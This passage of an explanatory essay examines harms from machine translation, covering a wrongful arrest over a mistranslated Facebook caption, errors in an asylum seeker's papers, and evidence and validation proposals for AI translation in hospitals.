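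The ruling gives the police a practical reason to use an interpreter, since a search based on a bad translation may be worthless in court. But a judge looks at a translation only if someone challenges it. If the officer had found nothing, the driver would probably have left, and neither of them would have learned that the question had been mistranslated.

### An arrest over "good morning"

In October 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker over a photo he had posted on Facebook. It showed him leaning on a bulldozer, with an Arabic caption that meant "good morning". Facebook's automatic translation rendered the caption as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Slate, citing the Guardian, says police questioned him. They released him after a few hours, once they realised the mistake.

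According to the press reports, no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest. Such an officer could have checked the caption in seconds, since it was a single word and the original was still online. The photo probably made the error more convincing, because people have used bulldozers in attacks and the false caption seemed to explain what he was doing with one.

The man had written to his friends in Arabic, and the police read his words through a machine translator that he had not chosen and could not correct. Slate mentions a similar case from 2012, in which Danish police wrongly confronted a Kurdish man about financing terrorism because of a mistranslated text message. ProPublica reported in 2019 that US immigration officials had instructions to use Google Translate when vetting refugees' social media posts. An agency that does this should have someone who knows the language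 read the original before it acts on anything alarming. That would take little time, because only a few posts will seem alarming.

### Mistakes in asylum papers

A Brazilian man whom reporters call Carlos spent six months in American immigration detention after fleeing gangs. Carlos, who spoke only Portuguese and could not read, filled in his asylum papers with a tablet's voice recorder and a translation app. Samara Zuza, a translator who later helped him, told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that the form sent to the court had the wrong city and state and that some sentences were reversed. She believes his first attempts to get out of detention were rejected because of these mistakes. Officials released him in May 2020, after he had started working with Zuza.

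Carlos could not have checked the form himself. He didn't know English, and he couldn't read, so a back-translation on the screen wouldn't have helped. The app would have had to read the English version back to him in Portuguese, sentence by sentence. The court could read the form but couldn't check it either, because it didn't know what he had said.

In the 2023 TRT World report, a translator at Respond Crisis Translation, a group that has translated more than 13,000 asylum applications, estimated that machine translation had caused problems in 40% of the Afghan cases he had worked on. This is weak evidence of how common such errors are, because it is one person's estimate and people whose papers have gone wrong are more likely to need his help. The group also has an interest in the question because it provides human translation. Nobody outside the government could give a better figure,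 because it was unclear how much American immigration agencies used these tools.

Translation software has improved since Carlos filled in his form, and would probably now get the name of his city right. But the improvement doesn't change who can check the form, and better English may make an official less likely to question it.

Many public bodies have had no rules on staff use of machine translation. In March 2020 CommSOFT, a company that works on making machine translation safer, asked 68 large public organisations in Britain for their policies on consumer translation tools. Slate reports that none had a policy and none monitored what their staff were doing. CommSOFT has a commercial interest in the answer, and the figures are old. But in a later survey, a third of British public service professionals said they had used machine translation at work, which suggests that staff were using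 it without a policy.

### When no interpreter is available

The hardest question is what a hospital should do when a patient arrives at night speaking only Somali and nobody on duty speaks it. Almost everyone agrees that staff should find some way to talk with her, but people disagree about whether allowing machine translation in that situation will make it normal in others.

Lopez Vera (2026), in *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting*, argues that routinely using AI in place of interpreters would give patients who don't speak English a lower standard of care. She accepts AI as a supplement when no professional is available. In her hypothetical example, a patient describes tightness in the chest with an idiom, which the machine translates as "discomfort" instead of "pressure". The doctor decides that it isn't urgent, while an interpreter would have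 asked what the patient meant. The article presents no new data, but the example describes the kind of error that neither the patient nor the doctor would notice.

She also cites a systematic review that found AI translation considerably less accurate into English than out of it, especially for non-European languages. Many of the encouraging results come from translating discharge instructions from English into the patient's language, so they don't show how well a machine translates what the patient says, which the diagnosis depends on.

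The case for using machines starts with the harm patients suffer without language help. A review by Briva-Iglesias (2026), *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare*, cites a meta-analysis in which patients who didn't share a language with their carers were more likely to return to hospital. Access to verified interpreting reduced the difference. This shows that patients need interpreting, but not that a machine can provide it.

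The evidence for machine translation is strongest for documents. In one study that Briva-Iglesias describes, GPT-4o's Spanish translations of instructions for children's care were comparable to professional ones. Another study tested AI translations into Spanish, Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali. Only the Spanish ones were no worse than professional translations, and only in adequacy and the severity of errors. A third found that machine translations corrected by a person could match or beat professional translations and took much less time. Briva-Iglesias concludes that AI can make translating medical documents faster and safer, but that the evidence doesn't justify removing expert review.

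For speech, he finds the research thinner and still regards professional interpreters as the standard for complex conversations. One review he cites found that they generally did better than both informal interpreters and most digital tools. In Feinberg and colleagues' test, the app made clinically significant errors about seven times as often as qualified interpreters. These results don't settle whether an app does better than a relative interpreting by phone, which would be more useful to know in the middle of the night, when no professional interpreter is available.

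Slator's *Why Medical AI Translation Validation Should be Different* describes a February 2026 proposal by Anyaegbuna and colleagues at Stanford University to require more evidence where AI translation carries more risk. For languages and uses that researchers have tested well, such as Spanish with GPT-4o, hospitals would mainly monitor whether quality stays stable. New kinds of tool, dangerous uses and languages with little digital text would need independent studies before any patient relied on the translations.

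The main test would be whether patients understand what to do, rather than how accurate the wording is. After reading the instructions, patients would have to identify which actions are safe, and those given AI translations would have to do about as well as those given human ones. This can catch errors that read fluently. A patient who reads "take eleven a day" easily understands the sentence, but gives the wrong answer when a researcher asks how many tablets to take.

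Such a study needs many patients. Suppose that 90% understand a human translation, and that researchers will accept a machine translation that is at most five percentage points worse. If the two are in fact equally good, they need this many patients in each group to have an 80% chance of showing it:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 565

With a limit of two points, which might suit a dangerous medicine, the number rises to about 3,500. The percentages and limits are invented. A single hospital will rarely see that many Somali speakers. This supports the Stanford group's plan for independent studies that all hospitals can use, with a public register so that nobody can hide bad results. The approach also suits documents better than conversations, where each patient hears different sentences.

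Until there are such studies, much depends on what counts as "unavailable". HHS accepts interpreters by telephone or video if the connection is clear and without delays, so having no interpreter in the building at night doesn't mean that none is available. A hospital can also create the shortage itself by cancelling its telephone interpreting service because staff have a translation app. To guard against this, it could have staff record whom they tried to reach, how long they waited and what they used the app for. It could also have an interpreter go over the important questions with the patient as soon as one is on the line.
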